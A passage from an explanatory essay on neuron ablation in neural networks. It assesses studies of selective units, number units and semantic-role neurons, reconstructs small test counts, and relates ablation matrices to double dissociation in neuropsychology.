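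Zhou and colleagues ran a control for the same problem. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which replaced the original units with an equal number of random mixtures of them. They then set one mixture to zero, rotated back, and scored the 365 classes as before. The worst-class drops were clearly smaller for the mixtures than for the original units. Both sets of drops are maxima over the same classes and images, so picking the maximum can't by itself explain the difference.

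The control is not fully conclusive, because the bias grows with the number of answers that change, and removing a real unit may change more answers than removing a mixture does. Removing real units did lower overall accuracy slightly more. The comparison also concerns the layer as a whole, so it supports the claim that units tend to be more specialised than random mixtures, but it doesn't confirm that any particular unit's worst class is the one it specialises in.

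The classes themselves are better evidence on that point, because youth hostels and bedrooms would rarely be the worst-hit classes for a bed unit by chance. Zhou and colleagues tested such matches more formally by training a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict a unit's worst-hit class from measures such as its selectivity for each class. On units from two other networks, the classifier was right 38% to 39% of the time, whereas picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right 0.3% of the time. Always guessing a class that is often hit would do somewhat better than random guessing, but probably not nearly as well as the classifier.

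The greedy group ablations have a similar weakness, since Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the same images to choose the units and to measure the damage. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by choosing the class first, ranking the units on training images and scoring the ablations on new ones. Their network, VGG-16, was larger and also trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

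For ski resorts, removing the four most important of the last convolutional layer's 512 units lowered this score from 81.4% to 64.0%. The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues repeated this for every class, removing the top 20 units left an average score of 53.0%. Averaging over every class largely rules out selection bias from choosing a class after seeing how much its score dropped.

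One class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of overall accuracy, so more than half of the 0.7-point fall must have come from classes other than ski resorts. The result therefore does not show that the 20 units served only ski resorts. The other classes may all have lost a little accuracy, or a few similar ones, such as other snowy scenes, may have lost a lot.

### Whether a network needs to learn selective units

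Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, replied with a different objection. Ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit, so it can show that the trained network relies on the unit, but not that the network had to learn a selective unit. They added that ablating single units can miss a function that several units share.

They therefore changed selectivity during training. Networks learn by reducing a loss, and Leavitt and Morcos added a term for the average selectivity of the units:

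loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. With α at −1, the average selectivity of ResNet18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

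A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective, so the penalty had not simply moved selectivity from single units to combinations of them.

These results are good evidence that image classifiers can do without much of the selectivity they normally learn. They don't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, because one network may rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though another could learn to recognise them without such a unit. The ablation results are relevant to editing or pruning an existing network, but only the training experiment can show whether good performance requires selective units.

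Leavitt and Morcos also measured accuracy over all classes, so their gain of 2 points could hide large losses on a few classes. In another paper from the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they recommended a test much closer to that of Zhou and colleagues. Their example of a strong hypothesis was that ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on examples that contain the feature, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. They also proposed removing combinations of neurons to see whether the network relies more on these than on single neurons.

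Morcos and Leavitt later co-authored *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which helped to explain why networks learn selective units at all. As ResNet-50 learned ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data, then fell again in the early and intermediate layers. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network significantly worse, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

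In the early and intermediate layers, removing the most selective units did less damage to overall accuracy than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more damage throughout training. The result for the last layers is a partial exception to the original finding of Morcos and colleagues, and it appears even in the overall score.

### Number units in a recurrent language model

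Single units in language models can also matter for narrow subsets of a task. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with 1,300 hidden units in two layers. Recurrent networks, which were common language models before transformers, read one word at a time and update a memory at each word.

Lakretz and colleagues tested whether the model could make a verb agree with its subject. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to be plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearer noun is singular. They counted the model as right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, then set each unit to zero, one at a time.

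Two units stood out. The table shows accuracy on sentences of this type, where "small" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Subject and nearer noun | Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | small | small |
| Singular, plural | the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| Plural, singular | the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
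| Plural, plural | the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small |

Removing unit 776 hurt the model only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 hurt it only when the subject was singular. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation, in which each lesion harms a task that the other largely spares. It is strong evidence of specialisation because it can't be explained by one kind of sentence being easier to disrupt.

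The pattern held when an adverb came before the verb, as in "the boys near the car kindly greet". Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects with a singular noun in between fell from 99.2% to 63.7%. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural noun in between fell from 91.2% to 54.0%. The effect was smaller but still present in sentences with two adverbs and no second noun ("the boy openly and deliberately greets"). Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects in these sentences fell from 98.7% to 82%, and without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects fell from 99.3% to 79.2%.

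In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that tracked whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, which is enough to choose the right verb form when the subject comes just before the verb. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

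The bias of the maximum applies here too, because Lakretz and colleagues picked the two most damaging units out of 1,300. But even if removing a unit changed half of all answers at random, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points for 600 sentences, and the largest of 1,300 such drops would be about 10 points. The drops in the table reach 33 and 44 points. The sentences reuse a small stock of words, so they are not fully independent, but the main findings also held in models trained from different random starting points. Both units also stored the subject's number while the model read the nearer noun, and their output weights had opposite effects on singular and plural verbs, which is consistent with the drops being real.

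Lakretz and colleagues also used a mixed collection of natural sentences. Removing unit 776, the plural unit, lowered accuracy on it from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had only a small effect. A researcher with just this test would have missed the singular unit.

Even an equal mix of the four conditions in the table could have hidden the effect of ablating unit 988. If scores on three conditions hadn't changed, the 33-point loss on the fourth would have lowered the average by only 8.3 points, less than the 10% that Lakretz and colleagues required before reporting a drop. Unit 776 would have met that threshold, because ablating it lowered scores on two of the four conditions and reduced the average by about 16 points.

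## Semantic-role neurons scored in both ways

Griffiths and Musolesi reported both the target score and the overall score for the same ablations of semantic-role neurons, so the two can be compared directly. Their results also show that a target score can easily mislead when the target subset contains only a few dozen examples.

### Roles, questions and models

In "Mary sold the book in March", Mary has the semantic role of Agent (the one who acts), the book is the Theme (what the action affects), and "in March" is the Time. Two other roles are Location (where the event happens) and Manner (how it happens). Semantic roles differ from grammatical functions such as subject and object. In "The book was sold by Mary", the book is the subject but still the Theme.

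Griffiths and Musolesi tested semantic roles with QA-SRL, a task that turns them into ordinary questions. For *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018), online workers saw a sentence with one verb marked, wrote questions about that verb from a simple template, and highlighted the answers. For a sentence about Alan Turing's 1950 paper, the questions included "Who published something?" and "When was something published?" The workers needed no training in linguistics, and in nine days they produced more than 265,000 valid question-answer pairs.

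The model receives a question followed by the sentence, and has to mark where the answer starts and ends. QA-SRL doesn't label the roles, so Griffiths and Musolesi took the labels from an automatic system that scored 86.5 F1 on a standard benchmark. Some examples in each role's subset therefore probably belong to another role.

They trained four small transformers from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Not counting embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), the models have 0.4 million parameters (Tiny), 3.2 million (Small), 18.9 million (Base) and 56.7 million (Medium). Tiny has two layers and Medium has eight.

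### How PCA picked the neurons

To find the role neurons, Griffiths and Musolesi recorded feed-forward activations on the validation examples and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces many activations with fewer components, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The first few components capture as much of the variation between examples as possible. A neuron's weight in a component is its loading.

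They then checked which components separated the roles, using a test that compares the differences between role averages with the spread within each role. From each component that passed (p < 0.0001), they took the five neurons with the largest loadings, positive or negative, up to 20 neurons per layer across all roles. In the Small model, most of the selected neurons were associated with quantities, so a layer could have only a few neurons for Agent or Time.

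The chosen neurons formed only loose groups. Across examples, the activations of two neurons for the same role had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons for different roles, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Some individual neurons look far more selective, but the ratio used to measure this can exaggerate their preference for a role. One neuron in the Small model was, on average, 40.7 times as active on Agent examples as across all roles. The models' activation function can return slightly negative values, which can cancel positive ones and leave the overall average, the divisor in this ratio, close to zero. If no activation were negative, the ratio could not exceed 4.8 for a role that makes up 20.8% of the examples.

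The neurons for Agent, Location and Manner were mostly in the first two layers, which suggests that their selectivity may come from question words rather than semantic roles. Questions about agents usually begin with "who" and questions about places with "where". Because the question is part of the input, a neuron that reacts to the word "where" could separate Location examples from the rest without representing roles.

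Griffiths and Musolesi fine-tuned each model only after zeroing the chosen neurons, so the scores reflect what the model could learn without them.

### The two scores side by side

The table below combines the role scores from the paper's main text with the overall scores from an appendix. Each figure is a change in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Scored on | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
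|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent questions | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Agent | all questions | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +5.8 |
| Time | Time questions | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Time | all questions | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Location | Location questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location | all questions | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Manner | Manner questions | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
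| Manner | all questions | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +4.6 |

Theme makes up 55.8% of the test, Agent 20.8%, Time 8.2%, Location 5.6%, and everything else, including Manner, 9.6%.

When the Medium model lost its Time neurons, the drop on Time questions took only 0.4 points off the overall score. The identity gives the change on all other questions:

Δ_off = (1.0 − 0.082 × (−4.9)) / 0.918 ≈ +1.5

Removing the Agent neurons from the same model raised the score on Agent questions by 14.4 points and the overall score by 5.8. The change on the rest was

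Δ_off = (5.8 − 0.208 × 14.4) / 0.792 ≈ +3.5

so Agent questions supplied about half of the overall gain. In the Base model, the two scores disagree in the other direction. Removing the Agent neurons raised the Agent score by 1.9 points but lowered the overall score by 0.2, which implies a fall of about 0.8 points on the other questions.

Neither set of results includes a separate score for Theme questions, which make up more than half of the test. The Medium model's gain of 1.5 points after losing its Time neurons could have come mostly from Theme questions, mostly from Agent questions, or from both.

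### Interference between roles

Griffiths and Musolesi attribute these results to interference, such as Time neurons suppressing more frequent roles. They think the Medium model's Agent neurons have come to harm performance even on the Agent role, perhaps because the larger model represents agents redundantly or coordinates its neurons badly. They conclude that Agent neurons are useful in smaller models but interfere in larger ones, while Time neurons remain useful at every size.

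Neurons can hinder a task. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, look for feed-forward neurons that lower the probability of the right answer and others that raise it. They try to improve performance by silencing the first group and doubling the activations of the second.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, tested more carefully whether removing components can improve performance. They studied attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each of four tasks, they used one set of questions to choose up to three heads whose removal raised the score, then measured the gain on different questions. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%,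 and the others ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed mathematically how training can produce a harmful head. They analysed a simple attention model that learns two equally common tasks that share an input feature. One task requires a weight of a on the feature, and the other should ignore it. Training produces a compromise weight of a/2, concentrated in particular heads. Removing those heads helps the task that should ignore the feature and harms the other.

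Griffiths and Musolesi propose something close to this for the Time neurons, but it doesn't fully explain their result. At the compromise weight, the feature contributes a squared error of a²/4 to each task. After its removal, the error is 0 on one task and a² on the other, so the average rises from a²/4 to a²/2. The overall result gets worse because training had already found the best compromise for this mixture of tasks. A conflict between roles can therefore explain why Time questions get worse while others improve, but not by itself why the overall score goes up. That requires either that the model stopped short of the best compromise or that the test measures something different from what training optimised. Either is possible here. Griffiths and Musolesi note, for instance, that the Medium model hadn't finished converging in pre-training.

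### Counting the answers behind the percentages

Converting the percentages back into numbers of questions makes a simpler explanation plausible. Griffiths and Musolesi don't report these numbers for the ablation test, so the counts below are reconstructed.

The method is adapted from *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), which checks published averages in psychology. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a whole number divided by 28. An average of 5.19 is then impossible, because 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21. Brown and Heathers start from a known number of people, but the same reasoning can recover an unknown number of questions.

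All 20 overall scores that Griffiths and Musolesi report for the ablation test, before and after ablation, are multiples of 0.2%. If the last digits were arbitrary, this would happen about once in a million times. The test therefore probably had 500 questions, each worth 0.2%. Griffiths and Musolesi also used 500 validation examples in another analysis of the same models. With 500 questions, the shares correspond to 279 Theme questions, 104 Agent, 41 Time and 28 Location.

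The role scores confirm this. Every Time score is a whole number out of 41, every Agent score is a whole number out of 104, and the Manner scores fit 26 questions. This pattern also suggests that the ablation test counted only completely right answers, since partial credit for overlapping words would rarely add up to whole numbers.

The table gives the reconstructed number of right answers before and after each role's own neurons were removed.

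| Role | Questions | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 104 | 3 → 0 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 15 | 10 → 25 |
| Time | 41 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 10 → 9 | 5 → 3 |
| Location | 28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Manner | 26 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

The "consistent" importance of Time neurons amounts to losses of one, two, one and two answers, all in the same direction but each from a single training run. These are net changes, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in total. If only six changed, all of them losses, the evidence would be fairly strong, because chance would produce that result one time in 64 if losses and gains were equally likely. But a net loss of six could also come from 16 answers lost and 10 gained, and chance would produce at least 16 losses among 26 changes about one time in six.

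Fine-tuning also adds noise, because the same model trained with different random seeds (the numbers that set the order of the examples and other random choices) gets different scores. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on a small reasoning test called COPA varied across five seeds with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores from three runs of a much larger model spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the paper tested. Small tests magnify such differences. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that one more right answer on a test of 30 mathematics problems raises the score by about 3 points, and on 41 Time questions the increase is 2.4 points.

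The same doubts apply to the overall gain in the Medium model. With its Time neurons removed, the model answered two fewer Time questions correctly and seven more of the other 459, a net gain of five. Removing the Location neurons produced a similar net gain of six.

### The Agent gain in the Medium model

The rise from 10 to 25 right answers on Agent questions is too large to dismiss as luck in individual answers. Even if the model lost all 10 of its original right answers and gained 25 new ones, the case least favourable to a real effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction only about once in 120 tries. The two fine-tuned models therefore differed on these questions, but this result doesn't show whether the Agent neurons caused the difference.

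The Medium model's overall results after losing each group make this doubtful.

| Neurons removed from Medium | Right answers out of 500 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 5.4% |
| Time | 32 | 6.4% |
| Location | 33 | 6.6% |
| Manner | 50 | 10.0% |
| Agent | 56 | 11.2% |

Removing any of the four groups helped, and removing the Manner neurons raised the overall score by 4.6 points, nearly as much as removing the Agent neurons did. Of the 23 extra correct answers after the Manner ablation, 22 were on questions about other roles. Some of these may well have been Agent questions, but the paper doesn't report the Agent score for that ablation. If removing the Manner neurons also greatly improves the Agent score, the improvement on Agent questions has little to do with the Agent neurons in particular.

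One possible explanation is that the intact Medium model came from an unlucky run. All four changes use its score as the baseline, so one bad run would make every ablation look beneficial. That model also scored lower in this test than Small (6.2%) and Base (7.6%), although Medium was the best of the four models in the paper's ordinary fine-tuning results, averaging 65.8% over five runs.

The gap between 65.8% and 5.4% is strange. Griffiths and Musolesi explain that the ablation test used a different set of examples, and stricter scoring would lower the figures further. Even so, models with untrained transformer layers reached 26.1% on the full validation set after training only their embeddings and output layer. Whatever the cause, the ablations started from a model that answered about one question in 19 correctly, and its behaviour may not match that of a model that can do the task.

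The gain was larger on Agent questions (14.4 points) than on the others (3.5 points), but this may not reflect a specific effect, because the intact model was already better at Agent questions. Right answers increased 2.5-fold on Agent questions and 1.8-fold on the others, so the relative gains differed much less than the gains in points. A run that went better overall could produce this pattern if the roles that are easier for the model improve first.

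### Location and Manner

Griffiths and Musolesi take the near-zero changes for Location and Manner as a sign that these roles lack specialised neurons or that the models represent them in a distributed way. But no intact model answered more than one Location question or one Manner question correctly, so removing even the neurons it completely depended on could have lowered its score on either role by at most one answer.

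Another of their experiments suggests that the models' scores on these roles can fall if they start high enough. Griffiths and Musolesi removed one whole layer at a time and reported, for each role, the layer whose removal did the most damage. The Location score fell by between 6 and 17 points, depending on the model, and the Manner score by between 5 and 24. Scores can't fall that far from baselines of 0 to 3.8%, so the layer experiment must have started from higher ones. Picking the worst layer from a single run exaggerates the damage, and a layer does much more than handle one role, so this experiment doesn't reveal specialised neurons, but it does mean that the zeros in the neuron experiment shouldn't count as evidence against them.

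Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, avoided a floor effect by keeping only sentences that the model completed correctly. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should be completed with a destination, but with an instrument if "with" replaces "to". They estimated how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to the correct completion, and kept the 200 strongest connections for each role. In Pythia-1B, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the estimated contribution for Location and 91% for Time, and the components differed largely from role to role.

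These figures are weaker evidence of localisation than they look, because the selected circuits contained only 31 to 36 components. If the percentages refer to the contribution within the circuit, as they appear to, 20 components are more than half of it. Each component is an attention head or an entire feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. Aljaafari and colleagues therefore give some reason to doubt that Location is spread evenly over the network, but they don't show that it has its own neurons.

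### Replications with five seeds

The study's best evidence comes from larger models that Griffiths and Musolesi did not pretrain. They repeated the experiment on two sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia, with five seeds each and random neurons as a control. This time they trained only the output layer that marks the answer, and did not retrain after removing the neurons. The table shows the change on the role's own questions, with the standard deviation over seeds.

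| Model | Role | Role neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Agent | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | Agent | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Agent | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
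| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6 | +0.4 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Time | −1.2 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |

The results still support two claims. The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models clearly depend on their Agent neurons for Agent questions, and in both families this dependence almost disappears in larger models. Choosing the neurons on validation data may have inflated the losses somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain losses of 8 or 9 points when ablating random neurons causes almost no loss.

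The evidence is weaker for the claim that Agent neurons become harmful in larger models. The paper says that its "sign reversal" replicates, but the only positive figure for Agent neurons in the replications is +0.5 in Pythia-410M, which is well within the variation between seeds. The loss does shrink towards zero in the replications. The gain of 14.4 points appears only in the Medium model's single run, and GPT-2 Small, which is bigger than that model, lost 9.4 points. Size alone therefore can't determine whether Agent neurons help or interfere.

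Time neurons are not consistently important either. Removing them had almost no effect on GPT-2 Small but lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 3.9 points, the opposite of the trend for Agent neurons. The drop is good evidence that one model needs its Time neurons for Time questions, and much stronger evidence than the one or two answers lost in each of the four small models. No comparable result replicates the overall gain from removing Time neurons, so the idea that they suppress other roles remains a hypothesis.

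For the replications, Griffiths and Musolesi report only the score on the role whose neurons were ablated, so these results also leave open whether any of the neurons are specialised. GPT-2 Small might have lost 9.4 points on Agent questions and none on other questions, or a similar amount on every kind of question, and the random control can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The Agent neurons in GPT-2 Small may do something less abstract than represent agents. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested that model and three others on sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther", where either animal could plausibly be the attacker. They compared the models' internal activity when the animals swapped roles and when only the grammar changed. They found little information about roles in any subset of the hidden units they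 examined, although some attention heads did carry it. Those units are part of the layers' outputs, whereas the Agent neurons are feed-forward neurons, so the two results don't contradict each other. But QA-SRL questions are often easier than these sentences, because a model can answer many of them by looking for a person's name when the question contains "who".

Questions such as "Who was invited?" could help separate these explanations, because they begin with "who" but ask for a Theme. If removing the Agent neurons harmed performance on these questions as much as on questions like "Who invited someone?", the neurons would probably be responding to "who" or to people. If it harmed performance only on the questions that ask for an Agent, the case that these neurons are specialised for Agents would be much stronger.

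## Scoring the examples the neurons should not serve

The random control for GPT-2 Small's Agent neurons leaves open the serious possibility that the group includes neurons that matter to everything the model does. Models have a few such neurons, and random ablations almost always miss them. Ablating a group that includes them lowers the target score whatever the target is.

### Neurons that everything depends on

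Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. For each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, trains and cups, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how strongly they activated on pictures of that object. They then set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until the model broke down. For dogs, this took five of the model's 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Perplexity on new pictures of dogs rose from 2.2 to more than 8,800, and the model stopped producing meaningful text. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

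Removing the same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object and also ruined the model's answers to prompts without a picture. With only a target score and a random control, they would have looked like excellent dog neurons. InstructBLIP, a similar model, is less fragile. Lu and colleagues had to remove between 1,200 and 10,600 of its neurons, depending on the object.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a brain-imaging method that separates a mixed signal into independent sources to find "functional networks", sets of units that are active together. Their units are the numbers a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons inside it. Removing ten networks, which they put at under 2% of GPT-2's units, cut the model's accuracy at sorting news articles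 by topic from 86.1% to 55.6%. Removing a random 15% of the units cut it only to 84.9%. Scores fell on all eight datasets they tried.

The number of units in the networks differs between datasets, so Liu, Gao and colleagues seem to have picked new networks for each one. In that case all eight losses are target scores, and each set of networks could be specialised for its own dataset. Their results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, make such specialisation unlikely. Removing ten networks took its score to exactly zero on five of seven datasets. Some of these datasets have only two possible answers, so a model that had lost just the relevant skill would still get many questions right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers.

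### The ablation-by-subset matrix

To see which abilities depend on which neurons, a researcher can remove each group in turn and score the model on every subset each time. The results form a matrix with one row per neuron group and one column per subset. The entry in row i and column j is

D_ij = score on subset j without group i − score on subset j before ablation

Here is an invented example with four groups of neurons, four kinds of question and a control group.

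| Neurons removed | Dates | Places | Names | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date neurons | −30 | −2 | −1 | −12 |
| Place neurons | −1 | −18 | −2 | −11 |
| Name neurons | −26 | −24 | −27 | −31 |
| Sum neurons | 0 | −1 | −1 | −14 |
| Random neurons | −1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

The target scores are on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right. A researcher who measured only these would find losses of 30, 18, 27 and 14 points and might call all four groups specialised.

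The rows show that removing the name neurons lowers the model's score by at least 24 points on every kind of question. Like the five neurons in LLaVA, they are important but not specialised.

Comparing the groups within each column rules out the sum neurons as a specialised group. Sums are easy to disrupt, losing at least 10 points whichever group is ablated, even the random one. Ablating the sum neurons lowers the score on sums by only 4 points more than ablating random neurons. This sensitivity also explains why the date neurons seem to matter for sums. Subtracting the random row changes their effect on sums from −12 to −2 but leaves an effect of −29 on dates.

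Even with the random row subtracted, ablating the name neurons would still appear to lower the model's score by 21 to 26 points on everything. It also complicates the column for places, because it lowers the score there more than ablating the place neurons does. The row for the place neurons still shows a large loss on places and little elsewhere, so this isn't evidence against their being specialised.

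The overall score for each row is the weighted average of its entries. If the four subsets are equal in size, removing the date neurons lowers the overall score by 11.25 points. Removing the name neurons, the least specialised group, lowers it by 27 points, so they look the most interesting when judged by the overall score.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage on the mind, have long interpreted small matrices of this kind, with patients in place of neuron groups. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, credits the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber with the main objection to this kind of evidence. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight while sparing the ability to do so by touch. In 1955, Teuber pointed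 out that this might only mean sight is more vulnerable to such damage.

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show how this can happen. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. The complex maze needed more of the cortex, but the damaged tissue wasn't specialised for it. Language models could easily show the same pattern if ablation makes them fail hard questions before easy ones.

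Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite problem. The two patients form a double dissociation, the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues found in their singular and plural units. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47% of words with irregular spelling. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. If irregular words were simply harder than invented words, WB would have had more trouble with them too.

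In the invented matrix, the date and place neurons form a double dissociation. But comparing the entries within each row is not always enough. Suppose two other groups give these results:

| Neurons removed | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −5 | −15 |
| Group B | −60 | −40 |

Ablating group A harms task Y more than task X, and ablating group B harms X more than Y. But ablating B also does much more damage to both tasks than ablating A. The two tasks might depend on a single shared resource, with performance dropping more on Y when a little of it is missing and more on X when most of it is. Ablating A would then remove a little of the resource and ablating B a lot. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact and says such a pattern should not count as evidence of separate modules.

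Comparing the entries within each column shows the problem, because X and Y both do worse without group B. For the date and place neurons, the result differs between columns. Dates do worse without the date neurons than without the place neurons, and the reverse is true for places.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

Some critics argue that even a clean double dissociation doesn't establish that a system has a separate part for each task. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) trained a network to map the spelling of words to their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the network made better use of its recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, when processing concrete words and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore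 impaired performance more on abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections impaired it more on concrete words, although the network had no module for either kind of word.

Bullinaria sees this as mostly a disagreement about terminology, which seems largely right. The double dissociation correctly detected that the two sets of connections did different work, but it would be a mistake to call one set "the abstract-word module". Neuron groups can be mislabelled in the same way. A group whose removal harms only date questions might store facts about dates, or it might process numbers between 1 and 31.

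Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found them in a network with a single mechanism and explained them as the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages such a network many times, a few lesions will hurt one task much more than the other, and a few will do the opposite. Two of these extreme cases, shown side by side, look like evidence of two modules. Researchers can largely avoid this problem in an ablation study by choosing the neuron groups before scoring them and publishing every row of the matrix.

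Bullinaria traces other early examples to very small networks, in which a single neuron can act as a module. In larger networks that spread each function over many neurons, damage generally produced only single dissociations. The one real exception was that damage throughout such a network could produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity each make a word more robust to damage. Two kinds of question that differ in two such ways could likewise show a double dissociation.

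Dunn and Kirsner argued in 1988 that a double dissociation does not generally imply separate modules, and they returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). They also identified a stronger pattern, the "reversed association", in which the two scores move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. This requires at least three conditions. According to a commentary by Kadlec and van Rooij, the pattern is enough to infer that at least two processes underlie the tasks.

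The intact model can serve as the third condition. In the invented matrix, removing the date neurons lowers the scores on both dates (−30) and places (−2). Removing the place neurons instead leaves a higher score on dates (−1) than removing the date neurons does, but a lower score on places (−18). A single resource could not produce this pattern if having more of it always helped both tasks, or always helped one and hurt the other. Groups A and B fail the test because both scores fall when group A is removed and fall further when group B is removed instead.

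Even if there are two processes, one need not handle dates and the other places. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's actual modules. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that each case has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence.

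Davies replies to the critics that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociations to prove anything. Psychologists also use reaction times, although these don't prove theories of the mind. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than the alternatives do. The critics' networks matter because they add alternatives to rule out.

Researchers who study language models are better placed to do this than neuropsychologists. A neuropsychologist compares two patients and has to assume that their minds were organised alike before their injuries, whereas a researcher can make both lesions in the same model. Neuropsychologists also assume that the undamaged parts of the mind still work as before. The remaining parts of an ablated model do, unless someone retrains it, as Griffiths and Musolesi did with their four small models.

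### A matrix of 46 tasks

Han and colleagues built matrices of this kind for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using up to 46 tasks per model. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, but for many of the tasks nobody has measured which of these networks people use.

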